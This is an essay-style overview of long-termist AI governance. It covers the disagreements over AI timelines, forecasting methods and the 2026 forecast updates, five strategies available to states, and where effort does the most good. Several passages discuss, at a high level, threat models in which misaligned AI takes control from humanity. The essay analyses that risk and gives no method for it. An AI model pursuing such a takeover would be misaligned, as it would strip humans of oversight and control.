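# Cruxes in long-termist AI governance: how views on timelines, trajectories, access and governance shape strategy

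## Long-termist AI governance and the assumptions that divide it

Long-termist AI governance is work on norms, laws and institutions for artificial intelligence (AI), judged mainly by how that work affects the long-term future. It includes treaties, statutes, company policies, technical standards and researchers' advice to officials. Its main subject is transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on society are at least comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Much of the worry concerns superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every domain.

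People in the field all want advanced AI to go well over the long run, but they recommend incompatible policies. Some want governments to halt the most advanced development everywhere. Others want the United States to build the most advanced systems first, and still others want governments to stay mostly out of the way while defences improve. The disagreement has spread beyond specialists. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported a split in September over calls for a coordinated slowdown. Much of the conflict comes from different assumptions about four factual questions: when transformative AI will arrive, how its capabilities will develop, how hard it is to obtain a powerful system, and whether governance works.

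### Extinction and lock-in

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh very heavily in what we do now. AlgorithmWatch, a watchdog group critical of the idea, wrote in a 2025 position paper that a longtermist gives the probability of human extinction more weight than a present-day improvement such as a new hospital.

An example with invented numbers shows where that weight comes from. Suppose a safety law would cut the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, but would also delay medicines that could have saved 50 million lives. About eight billion people are alive, so the law would save 8 million of them on average, and a voter who counts only the living should reject it. Now suppose that 800 billion more people will live later if humanity survives. Counting them adds another 800 million lives saved, far more than the delay would lose. But if the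 law cut the risk by ten percentage points, it would save 800 million people alive today, and both voters would support it. Longtermism therefore matters most to the choice when the risk is small. Someone who thinks extinction is quite likely within a decade can make preventing it the top priority without considering distant generations.

Lock-in matters for the same reason. The term covers any harmful arrangement of values or institutions that the world can't later undo. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a stable, global authoritarian regime as its example. Past tyrannies ended when the tyrant died, the army changed sides or a neighbour invaded. If AI prevented a regime from ending in these ways, every later generation would suffer under it.

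Reducing one of the two dangers can increase the other. In the *Summary* (2026) of its agenda, MIRI concedes that any safe path probably needs some coordination, and that coordination leaves fewer parties in control of AI. MIRI thinks the resulting danger of authoritarian lock-in is fairly low if many countries build the controls together, but higher if one country has already won a decisive advantage. Others are more worried. Constantin's *DealBook AGI panel* (2026) describes a clash between Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who called for a pause in frontier training, and the entrepreneur Max Hodak, who said that a training ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state".

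### A field without a shared plan

By the early 2020s, people in the field said they lacked "strategic clarity". Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at the foundation Open Philanthropy, described the problem in 2021. The foundation had been making such grants since about 2015 but had struggled to find enough good ones. This was partly because few people shared its concern for the long-term future, and partly because nobody could say with much confidence which intermediate goals would make a good outcome more likely, or even which would do no harm. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing this with other veterans of the field and found very little consensus, perhaps less than a few years earlier. They disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress lowers the risk, and about whether developers could reliably align a broadly superhuman system with human values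 at all. He advised building skills and credibility for a later "crunch time", which he thought would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060.

One reader, who had helped governments with long-term decisions, objected that hardly anyone had seriously tried to set intermediate goals, and that doing so wasn't very difficult. The reader thought everyone could agree, for instance, that the officials who will face the big decisions should be well equipped to make them. Muehlhauser replied that a fair number of people had tried privately, but had usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already lean towards their conclusions. Some people doubted even the goal of better-informed government, though mostly because they thought it unimportant rather than harmful. Both the reader and Muehlhauser may be right. It is easy to find uncontroversial goals, but they give little help in choosing between,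 say, slowing AI down and speeding it up.

In 2022, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas distinguished three things that people had been conflating. Strategic clarity means having a grounded account of how AI and policy work that is good enough to plan from. Strategic consensus means that almost everyone in the field shares the same plan. Strategic coherence is a much weaker condition, requiring only that different groups' efforts don't catastrophically undermine one another. Maas doubted that the field needed consensus. Having several groups with clear but different plans could be acceptable, or even better, provided that they don't interfere with one another.

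Some of the uncertainty has since been resolved, at least for people who expect advanced AI soon. *Foundational Beliefs* (2026), a forum essay, notes that ten years ago people could ask only in the abstract what role the American government should play. If artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives within a few years, the Trump administration will govern the United States, Xi Jinping will govern China, and the developer will be Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. These answers depend on the essay's forecast, which gives even odds of AGI by the end of 2029, and they don't apply for a reader who expects AGI in 2045.

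### Cruxes, values and words

An assumption is a crux if changing your mind about it would change what you recommend. For example, two friends have a plane to catch. One wants to take the train, and the other wants a taxi, believing the railway is on strike. The crux is whether there is a strike, which they can settle by checking the timetable. They may also disagree about whether the train has the better view, but that isn't a crux, because it wouldn't change either friend's choice.

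Whether a disagreement is a crux depends on the decision. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Their main disagreement was over an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that one would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Both said society should have a serious plan for such an event, so the gap between their estimates makes no difference to that decision. The gap does matter for whether companies should slow down now. Kokotajlo thinks that without a substantial slowdown humans will probably lose control within a couple of years, whereas Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Other differences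 may also contribute to their disagreement about slowing down, since Patel identified another crux between them, about how well future AIs that far outnumber and outthink humans would treat us.

Forecasts cannot settle differences in values. The dispute between Hendrycks and Hodak is only partly about facts. Inspectors and chip engineers can help estimate how much surveillance a training ban would need, but how much surveillance is worth accepting to lower the risk of extinction is a question of values. If both men accepted the same estimate, any remaining dispute would be about values or about some other fact that neither has mentioned. *Foundational Beliefs* argues that, because of their age, Donald Trump and Xi may have their best personal chance of survival in fast progress towards AGI and life-extending medicine, even at a considerable risk to everybody else. A leader who reasoned that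 way could accept every forecast made by the people asking for a pause and still refuse to pause.

Disagreements that look like clashes of values sometimes rest on a question of fact. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) complained that sophisticated people worry far too much about over-regulation, when under-regulating dangerous AI would do vastly more harm. Grace also thinks it unlikely that humanity, having stopped AI development, would fail to restart it for an extremely long time. Someone who expects a stop to last for centuries would count nearly everything AI could bring as lost, which is an enormous loss on a longtermist view. For that person, the permanence of a stop could well be a crux.

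Other disagreements are about words. Maas's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023) collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, some based on the system's form, others on how developers reach it, its effects on society or its dangerous abilities. Two people can agree on everything current models can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Definitions also matter when comparing forecasts. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, but these are different events, so the gap between the dates doesn't measure how much the two forecasters disagree.

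The choice of words still matters, because a statute's definition determines who has to obey it. Maas cites the American export controls of the 1990s, which covered "high-performance computers" and set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary machines kept overtaking that threshold, and officials had to raise it six times within a decade.

### Where the four assumptions belong

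Most factual cruxes in the field are about what Maas calls strategic parameters. These are features of the world, such as the speed of AI progress, that determine which governance strategies are suitable. Maas's literature review, *Advanced AI Governance* (2023), sorts them into technical, deployment and governance parameters.

Two of the four assumptions, timeline and trajectory, are technical parameters, which describe the technology and its dangers. The timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. The trajectory is the path development takes, including how fast and how smoothly capabilities grow and whether warning signs come before a dangerous jump. Maas also counts alignment difficulty as a technical parameter, meaning how hard it is to make powerful AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. It isn't one of the four assumptions, but it often comes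 up with them because a fast trajectory is much less frightening to someone who thinks alignment is easy.

Deployment parameters describe who is likely to build advanced AI and how they'll behave. They include the distribution of chips and talent, the shape of the supply chain and how cautious developers are. The assumption about access mostly belongs in this category. It concerns the access threshold, which is the money, computing power, skill and secret knowledge that an actor needs to build, copy or run a system of a given capability. But the threshold also depends on technical progress, because better algorithms lower it.

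The assumption about whether governance works falls under governance parameters, which cover public and official opinion, existing rules, states' capacity to enforce new ones, and obstacles to agreement between rivals. AI itself could change these. The review cites work on how AI might affect the way international law is made and enforced and the way arms agreements are monitored.

Even one assumption can change how the field should spend its time. *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, an introductory overview, notes that slowly building a large field of experts looks less promising if transformative AI is coming soon.

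### Fifteen perspectives and an objection

These assumptions tend to come in clusters, along with an idea of what success would look like and a few favourite historical analogies. Maas (2022), in *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, listed 15 such clusters and gave each a slogan. The last, "Perspective X", is a placeholder for perspectives not on the list. Two others are arguments for working on something else, either because transformative AI is impossible or unpredictable or because other existential risks are more pressing.

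Partisans back one contender in the race to transformative AI and help it get there first, safely or in the service of good values. Coalitional thinkers want a joint programme, so that there is no race and everyone shares the benefits. People with the Containing view want the world to delay the technology or never build it. Among those who would regulate, the Anticipatory camp wants rules written today for future transformative systems, while the Adaptation-enabling camp doubts that such foresight is reliable and would rather keep institutions flexible enough to change later.

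One reader of the post identified with ten of the perspectives, restated the list as ways of making the future go better, and concluded, "We should more or less do all of these!" Another pointed out that beliefs predict strategy less well than Maas's tables suggested. If you know that someone favours a certain strategy, you can guess a good deal about how optimistic they are about technology and government, but the same degree of optimism is compatible with several strategies.

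Maas conceded much of this. The perspectives aren't mutually exclusive, and under present uncertainty a portfolio is probably better than any single one. But the case for spreading effort rests on the uncertainty. As people become more confident about particular scenarios, some of the work stops being a good investment. And some of it collides: an Anticipatory advocate would talk to policymakers openly about AGI, which several other camps would for their own reasons prefer to avoid, and a community that has sided with one contestant will find it harder to broker a coalition. (Maas also gave a preferred mix, which changes with timelines and the odds of alignment.)

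The objection holds up well for research and preparation, but less well for government policy. A foundation can pay one team to design inspections for a treaty and another to improve vaccines. *Foundational Beliefs* recommends this kind of spread because greater transparency from AI companies would help in many futures, while verification methods for a pause would be vital in some and irrelevant in others. The cruxes are hard to avoid when deciding what states should do, because some of the options conflict. A state can't race to build superintelligence and observe a worldwide halt at the same time, and it would struggle to win a rival's trust for an agreement while threatening to wreck the rival's data centres.

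### Five strategies

Most proposals for states come close to one of five strategies.

Cooperative regulation lets development continue under national and international rules. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin et al., 2024) calls this strategy Cooperative Development and describes its aim as keeping trustworthy developers ahead in capabilities.

A national or allied project tries to win the race. In the American version that MIRI describes, the government takes some control of domestic development, perhaps through a central effort like the Manhattan Project, and uses export controls and tight security to keep chips and secrets from rivals. It aims to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world by reaching superintelligence first.

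An international halt stops the advance of dangerous capabilities everywhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a group of states in capping the size of training runs and restricting dangerous research, while people keep the safe applications they already have. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a milder proposal, a scenario that recommends delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 through action by the same two governments. Life would still change greatly during the delay, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo about the plan.

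Light regulation with strong defences leaves most decisions to the companies and relies on society's ability to withstand misuse. Since powerful models would probably spread widely, its supporters focus on protective technology, an approach called defensive acceleration. MIRI thought this was the closest of its scenarios to the situation in April 2026, at least in its light regulation.

In deterrence by threatened sabotage, each country watches its rivals' AI projects and threatens to disable any that goes too far, by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by destroying data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a version in 2025 called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

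MIRI accepts only the halt, a conclusion that depends heavily on its view that loss of control is the likely default if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. If that is right, winning the race is worthless, because the machines would end up with the power. A reader who expects alignment to be manageable can agree with MIRI about the dangers of war and tyranny and still prefer one of the other strategies.

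People who share the same values and fears can still disagree about strategy because they expect AI to develop differently. A lawyer and a biologist might advise the same minister. Both care about future generations, and their greatest fear is that someone will use AI to design a pandemic that ends civilisation. The lawyer believes that for decades only a few giant data centres will be able to train or run a model capable of this. Inspectors could then find them all, so the lawyer recommends an international halt. The biologist believes that within three years such a model will run on hardware that any university owns. A treaty would then bind the governments that signed it but not the people both advisers fear, so the biologist would rather fund vaccines, air filters and the screening of DNA orders. If the biologist learned that the hardware would stay scarce, the two could recommend the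 same policy.

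## Why forecasts of advanced AI differ

Forecasts of advanced AI, like Kokotajlo's and Erdil's, are often about different events. Even within one survey, forecasts for two milestones can be 69 years apart. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) collected answers from 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, and Katja Grace and colleagues published the full results in 2025. The respondents' combined forecast gives an even chance that by 2047 unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a milestone called high-level machine intelligence. The date for an even chance of full automation of labour, when machines could take over every occupation, is 2116.

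An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task ought to be able to do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, suggests that the later date for jobs allows for deployment as well as ability. But the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, for both milestones, so much of the gap probably comes from the wording of the questions. AI Impacts remarked that the two questions had "as always" received very different answers.

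The RAND report is the best overview of these disputes, but language models drafted most of its text, and the human authors who checked it missed an error. Its methods chapter wrongly describes the 2047 milestone as machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That definition belongs to an easier milestone in Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), an older survey with an overall median of 2040.

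Sarma and colleagues separate three events that people call the arrival of AGI: a company has a capable system, customers use it widely, and the economy measurably changes. Years may pass between one event and the next, so a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

A single year also leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own median, for AI powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned, is 2038, with an 80% range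 from 3 to 100 years away. With a range that wide, one person can truthfully stress that transformation might be three years away, and another that it will more likely take ten or twenty.

### Four ways to make a forecast

**Expert surveys** turn opinions into a curve in two steps, as *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains. Each respondent gives a few pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. Analysts fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Both steps take judgement. Suppose three researchers put the chance of a milestone by 2040 at 10%, 20% and 90%. The average is 40% but the median is 20%, so the method of combining them can move the headline date by years. Averaging the dates themselves is worse. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the group from an AGI conference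 had a median of 2040 and a mean of 2073, because respondents could choose dates as distant as the year 5000 but none in the past.

The respondents know the technology, but none of them has a track record of predicting AGI. People who choose to work on AI may also be unusually optimistic about it. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of old predictions which found that forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked, though the dataset was small. Answers can also shift quickly, as when the median for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 about 14 months later.

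Expert forecasts can be badly wrong. In a newer survey, from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

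**Forecasting platforms** such as Metaculus and Manifold collect predictions from many people, reward accuracy and publish a running aggregate. The aggregate changes with the news faster than a yearly survey can, and the platforms' short-term forecasts have a good record. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. However, a platform has to specify exactly what counts as AGI, and a test that a referee can apply is usually easier to pass than the broad idea people have in mind, so the forecast date is earlier. On markets where people bet money, a question that pays out in 20 years ties up their stakes and attracts few traders, so a rich participant with an interest in the answer could move the price.

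**Compute-based models** estimate how much computing AGI would need and project when developers will be able to afford it. The best known is Biological Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. It uses estimates of the human brain's computing capacity to gauge how much AGI would need, and its median forecast was around 2050. But estimates of the brain's capacity differ by factors of many thousands, and nobody has shown that matching it would produce AGI.

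How much such an error matters depends on how fast compute grows. The compute used to train the leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold growth, needing a thousand times more compute would delay AGI by just over four years. If growth slowed to one doubling every two years, because companies could no longer multiply their spending, the delay would be about 20 years. Updated versions give earlier dates. The RAND report mentions central estimates around 2030, but its only source for them is a Substack post from February 2025.

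**Extrapolation of task length** starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR times human professionals on a range of tasks and finds the length of task that an AI agent succeeds at 50% of the time. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released in November 2025, reached nearly five hours. Reaching a 40-hour working week would take about three more doublings. At seven months per doubling, that would happen around August 2027, and at four months, around November 2026.

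Forecasts that extrapolate the length of tasks AI can complete need an endpoint, which is hard to choose. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project say they don't know what task length would let a company replace its programmers, or whether any finite length would. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. In their simplest model, the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses in August 2026 were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the point where a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. The uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

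The forecast date depends heavily on the starting figure. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of about 4 in April 2026, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. A METR study measured between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought these figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to spring 2029. Self-reports call for caution because, in an early-2025 METR experiment, experienced developers worked 19% slower with AI tools but believed they had worked 20% faster. The tools have since improved greatly, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed.

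Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on task length, uplift and revenue all gave roughly the same date. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, and the group acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views.

### Whether current methods scale to general ability

Forecasters who agree on what counts as advanced AI can still disagree about whether the current method of training large neural networks on more and more data and compute will produce it.

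The best argument that scaling will keep improving AI models is its record. Over several orders of magnitude, each doubling of compute or data has cut a model's prediction error by a roughly constant fraction, and there is no obvious reason for that to stop at any particular size. The improvements have also been broad. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Patel (2026) gives the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Researchers invented it for translation, but it also works for writing and generating images.

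The best opposing argument is that lower prediction error doesn't guarantee the particular abilities that matter. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, thinks that language models lack an internal model of the world, can't plan, and need a different design. Good-quality human-written text is also finite, and one estimate is that developers will use up the public stock between 2026 and 2032. A stronger version of the argument is that current systems may be unable to invent the design that should replace them, in which case automating AI research wouldn't help.

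Later results have undermined some of the sceptics' evidence. The RAND report cites a 2024 study of failures in multi-step mathematical reasoning, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. It is now hard to argue that these systems can only recombine what they have read, at least in mathematics. But mathematicians can check a proof, and most work has no such test. Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, concedes that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job.

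Patel thinks narrow success will be enough, because AI research is more like mathematics than video editing. If AI gets good at improving learning methods, those methods will help with everything else. Cindy Wu, a critic, replied that the hard part is defining a measure of progress that a system can't game. Patel suggested several, including how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game and whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also cited a study he had commissioned of public training data from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better network designs did. It also found that the data had improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text, which ordinary machine-learning researchers produce. This partly answers the worry about running out of text. However, Patel's measures might not detect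 the judgement a good editor has.

Higher benchmark scores won't settle whether current methods are enough, because both sides expect them. Sarma and colleagues would test whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train can handle unfamiliar tasks, causal reasoning and long chains of steps. If such models remained brittle, the sceptics would have a much stronger case. But the test requires distinguishing real generalisation from very good interpolation, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. The phrase "current methods" is also ambiguous. Todd attributes recent progress not only to larger training runs but also to reinforcement learning, extra computing while a model answers, and software that lets models act as agents. Someone who said in 2022 that bigger training runs wouldn't be enough and someone who said that deep learning would keep working could therefore both think they were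 right.

### How fast capability spreads

Diffusion is the spread of an existing capability through the economy and society. People who agree that AGI will exist in 2030 could still disagree by decades about when it will transform ordinary life.

People who expect AI to diffuse slowly point to electricity, which American factories adopted two to four decades before productivity rose across whole sectors. A hospital or bank adopting a new system has to retrain staff, satisfy regulators and decide who is liable for mistakes, and physical work also needs robots. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of this view, which they call "AI as normal technology". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

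People who expect AI to diffuse quickly point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Their better argument is that future systems could help firms adopt them, whereas electricity couldn't redesign a factory. A sufficiently capable AI could learn how a firm works, write the missing software and help satisfy the regulator, and competition would push hesitant firms to let it.

The data fit both views. Todd estimates that 5.7% of work tasks were done with AI help at the end of 2025, against the 4% that most forecasters had expected, yet there have been no large effects on GDP or employment. An older study of Danish workers also found minimal effects up to early 2024. This pattern is consistent with slow diffusion, but also with the early years of a transformative technology, because firms must first invest in reorganising themselves. Sarma and colleagues therefore doubt that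 current adoption figures can settle the dispute. A better test will come when companies can buy AI that does a whole office job unaided. If most still take ten years to use it well, the historical comparison will have held.

Sarma and colleagues derive three types of forecaster from these disagreements and a further one about how fast AI would improve after reaching human level. They divide one of the three types in two.

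| Type of forecaster | Do current methods suffice? | How fast will AI spread? | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Yes, with small improvements | Probably fast | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Paradigm shift advocate, nearer end | No, but targeted new designs will | Uncertain | AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s |
| Paradigm shift advocate, sceptical end | No, deep learning has fundamental limits | No particular view | AGI in the 2050s or later |
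| Economic sceptic | Possibly | Slowly | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

The economic sceptic doesn't belong on the same scale as the others, because a person can expect AGI in 2029 and still think most offices will look familiar in 2040.

### Where forecasters stood in November 2026

By late 2026 the early dates had reached the trade press. Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reported experts' view that superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027. Kokotajlo's forecasts are the best-documented case, and they have moved in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that his median date for AGI moved from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022. It stayed there until January 2025, moved to 2028 that February, and was still 2028 when the group published its scenario *AI 2027* in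 April. It then moved to the end of 2029 in August and to December 2030 by January 2026.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous models did, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point.

METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worked out that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. The whole group now thinks that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. A superhuman AI researcher here means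 AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Individual members put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

Kokotajlo moved his dates later and then earlier, both times largely because of how much AI seemed to be speeding up AI research. Outsiders can hardly measure this speed-up. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's overall pace had increased by a factor of anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and at the low end much of the reason for the move to earlier dates would disappear. The group's simple extrapolations point to dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, but several of them rely on Anthropic's figures, so they are not independent confirmations.

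Patel has also moved his forecast earlier. His median was 2032 for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He now expects superintelligence, a higher bar, by 2030.

Erdil remains more cautious than Kokotajlo or Patel, but his forecasts have moved earlier too. In 2025 he gave 2045 as the date for automating all remote work. He now gives 2040 for full automation, which is a broader goal. On 27 November he told Patel that his disagreement with Kokotajlo stems from their views on a software-only singularity, in which AI improves itself enormously while the supply of chips stays fixed. He said he disagreed on the same point with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had argued in the podcast's previous episode that extreme superintelligence could come soon.

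### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

In October 2026 Todd, a writer who had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, checked how forecasts had fared over 18 months. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, as what they promised in six months typically took six to 18 months.

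Todd had been more bullish than most, but his forecasts of AI's test scores were still too low. He had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he had forecast 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own revenue forecast, $225 billion, may prove too high. *AI 2027* was comparatively accurate, with events moving at 70 to 90% of the pace in its scenario.

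Other forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right. The median forecast was about 13 points too low on a test of simple computer use and 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test.

Todd's misses are also less independent than they look. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, and many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. When the faster trend continued, those forecasts all missed. A dozen errors with a common cause should count as closer to one error than to twelve, so they don't justify bringing every long-range date forward by the same proportion.

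The survey result on mathematics bears more directly on long-range forecasts. Researchers seem to have been off by about 28 years on a question about their own technology, which is a good reason to distrust the 2047 date that a similar group gave for high-level machine intelligence. Even so, how far someone should revise a late date depends on the reason for it. A forecaster who expected transformation in 2045 because AI would struggle with original mathematics no longer has the main reason for that date. If the reason was that firms and regulators move slowly, there is much less need to revise, since most forecasters were right that GDP and employment would show no large effect by now. Anyone forecasting AI in 2040 also has to guess what will happen to progress once companies can't keep multiplying their spending, and 18 months of rapid spending growth can't show that.

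## What short and long timelines recommend

The weight a scenario deserves is its probability multiplied by the leverage of effort in it, meaning the expected good that a unit of effort does if the scenario turns out to be real. Someone who gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving soon and a 70% chance of arriving late therefore needs to compare leverage in each scenario before deciding which to prepare for.

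Suppose there is a 30% chance that timelines are short, and that work aimed at either scenario helps only if that scenario occurs. If a year of work aimed at long timelines would do one unit of good, its expected value is 0.7. A year aimed at short timelines has a higher expected value only if it would do more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, units of good when timelines are short. This break-even figure rises to 9 if the chance of short timelines is 10%, and falls to 1 if it is 50%.

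The rule applies to the next unit of effort rather than to everything a field does. The first people to work on an urgent problem take the best projects, so leverage falls as others join. Eventually the next person would do more good preparing for the other scenario, so a field that followed the rule would usually end up dividing its effort.

### Where effort does the most good

People who favour working on short timelines point out that few others are preparing for AI that arrives within a year or two, so each extra person makes more difference. They also think AI is more likely to seize control from humanity if it comes early, because governments and companies will have had little time to fix the problem themselves. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) accepts that both points are important but argues that they leave out a good deal.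 It compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

Longer timelines give the field more time to grow. The effective altruism community, a movement that funds much AI safety work, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would multiply by between two and six from 2027 to 2035. Takeoff would probably be slower too, because if each improvement in AI is harder to make, AI both arrives later and advances more slowly afterwards. Institutions would then have more warning, and might have a long period in which they could use AI systems of about human level, still under human control, to work on the remaining problems.

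The note's most original point is that preventing an AI takeover does more good if the future it saves is better, since the value of this work is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of a future without takeover. Two Forethought researchers estimated the second factor by multiplying the probabilities that no tiny group seizes nearly all power, that no other catastrophe strikes, that people with good enough values have influence, and that those people reflect and bargain well enough to act on their values. On a scale where 1 is a near-best future, one researcher estimated 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, and the other estimated 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043 for the same years.

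The two disagree greatly about how good the future will be, but both rate the 2035 scenario highest, at 29% and 54% above the 2027 scenario. So cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably meet that condition and should concentrate on short timelines. It advises funders to focus on timelines closer to 2035, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two. Some people want to improve a future without AI takeover, for example by preventing coups. Their work matters only if humanity avoids takeover, which Forethought considers more likely on longer timelines, so it tentatively advises them to focus on timelines closer to 2045.

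Both sides' arguments have weaknesses. A high risk of takeover doesn't by itself mean high leverage, because leverage depends on how much a person can reduce that risk. A team that could cut a 50% risk by 0.1 percentage points before the deadline would do less than one that could cut a 20% risk by 0.5 percentage points. Neglect is also a weaker reason than it sounds, at least within the field. Ord writes in his Forethought essay on broad timelines that he sees many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than for work aimed at long ones.

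The argument from growth is weaker than it looks because everyone else's resources grow too. If each doubling of the field's total effort does about the same amount of good, growth gives no advantage. A donor who has a thousandth of the field's money in 2027 and invests it at the field's growth rate will still have a thousandth in 2035. Forethought partly accounts for this, noting that great opportunities will be scarcer once governments and other philanthropists step in.

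The estimates of the future's value are even less certain. The researchers call many of their inputs "illegible guesses" and say that repeating the exercise on another day could easily rank short timelines first. (The first researcher's inputs for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, but this doesn't change the order.) Much of the fall after 2035 comes from a judgement that authoritarian governments, especially China's, will have more influence by then. A reader who rejects that judgement would rate the late scenario higher.

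I would trust the advice to people who can act now more than the numbers behind it.

By December 2026, the earliest of the three dates was about a year away, which strengthens the case for putting experienced people on urgent work rather than training new people to do it.

### What each view favours

If timelines are one or two years, the useful measures are those that companies and existing agencies can take within months. Companies can secure their model weights (the trained parameters) and their research secrets. Paul Christiano wants them to pause algorithmic progress until they have done so, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). Companies can also track how much of their own research AI is doing, and give government testers access to models before release. Transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, which Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball discussed in Cognitive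 Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, are also useful if they can take effect quickly. Technical researchers would write detailed plans around techniques that already work.
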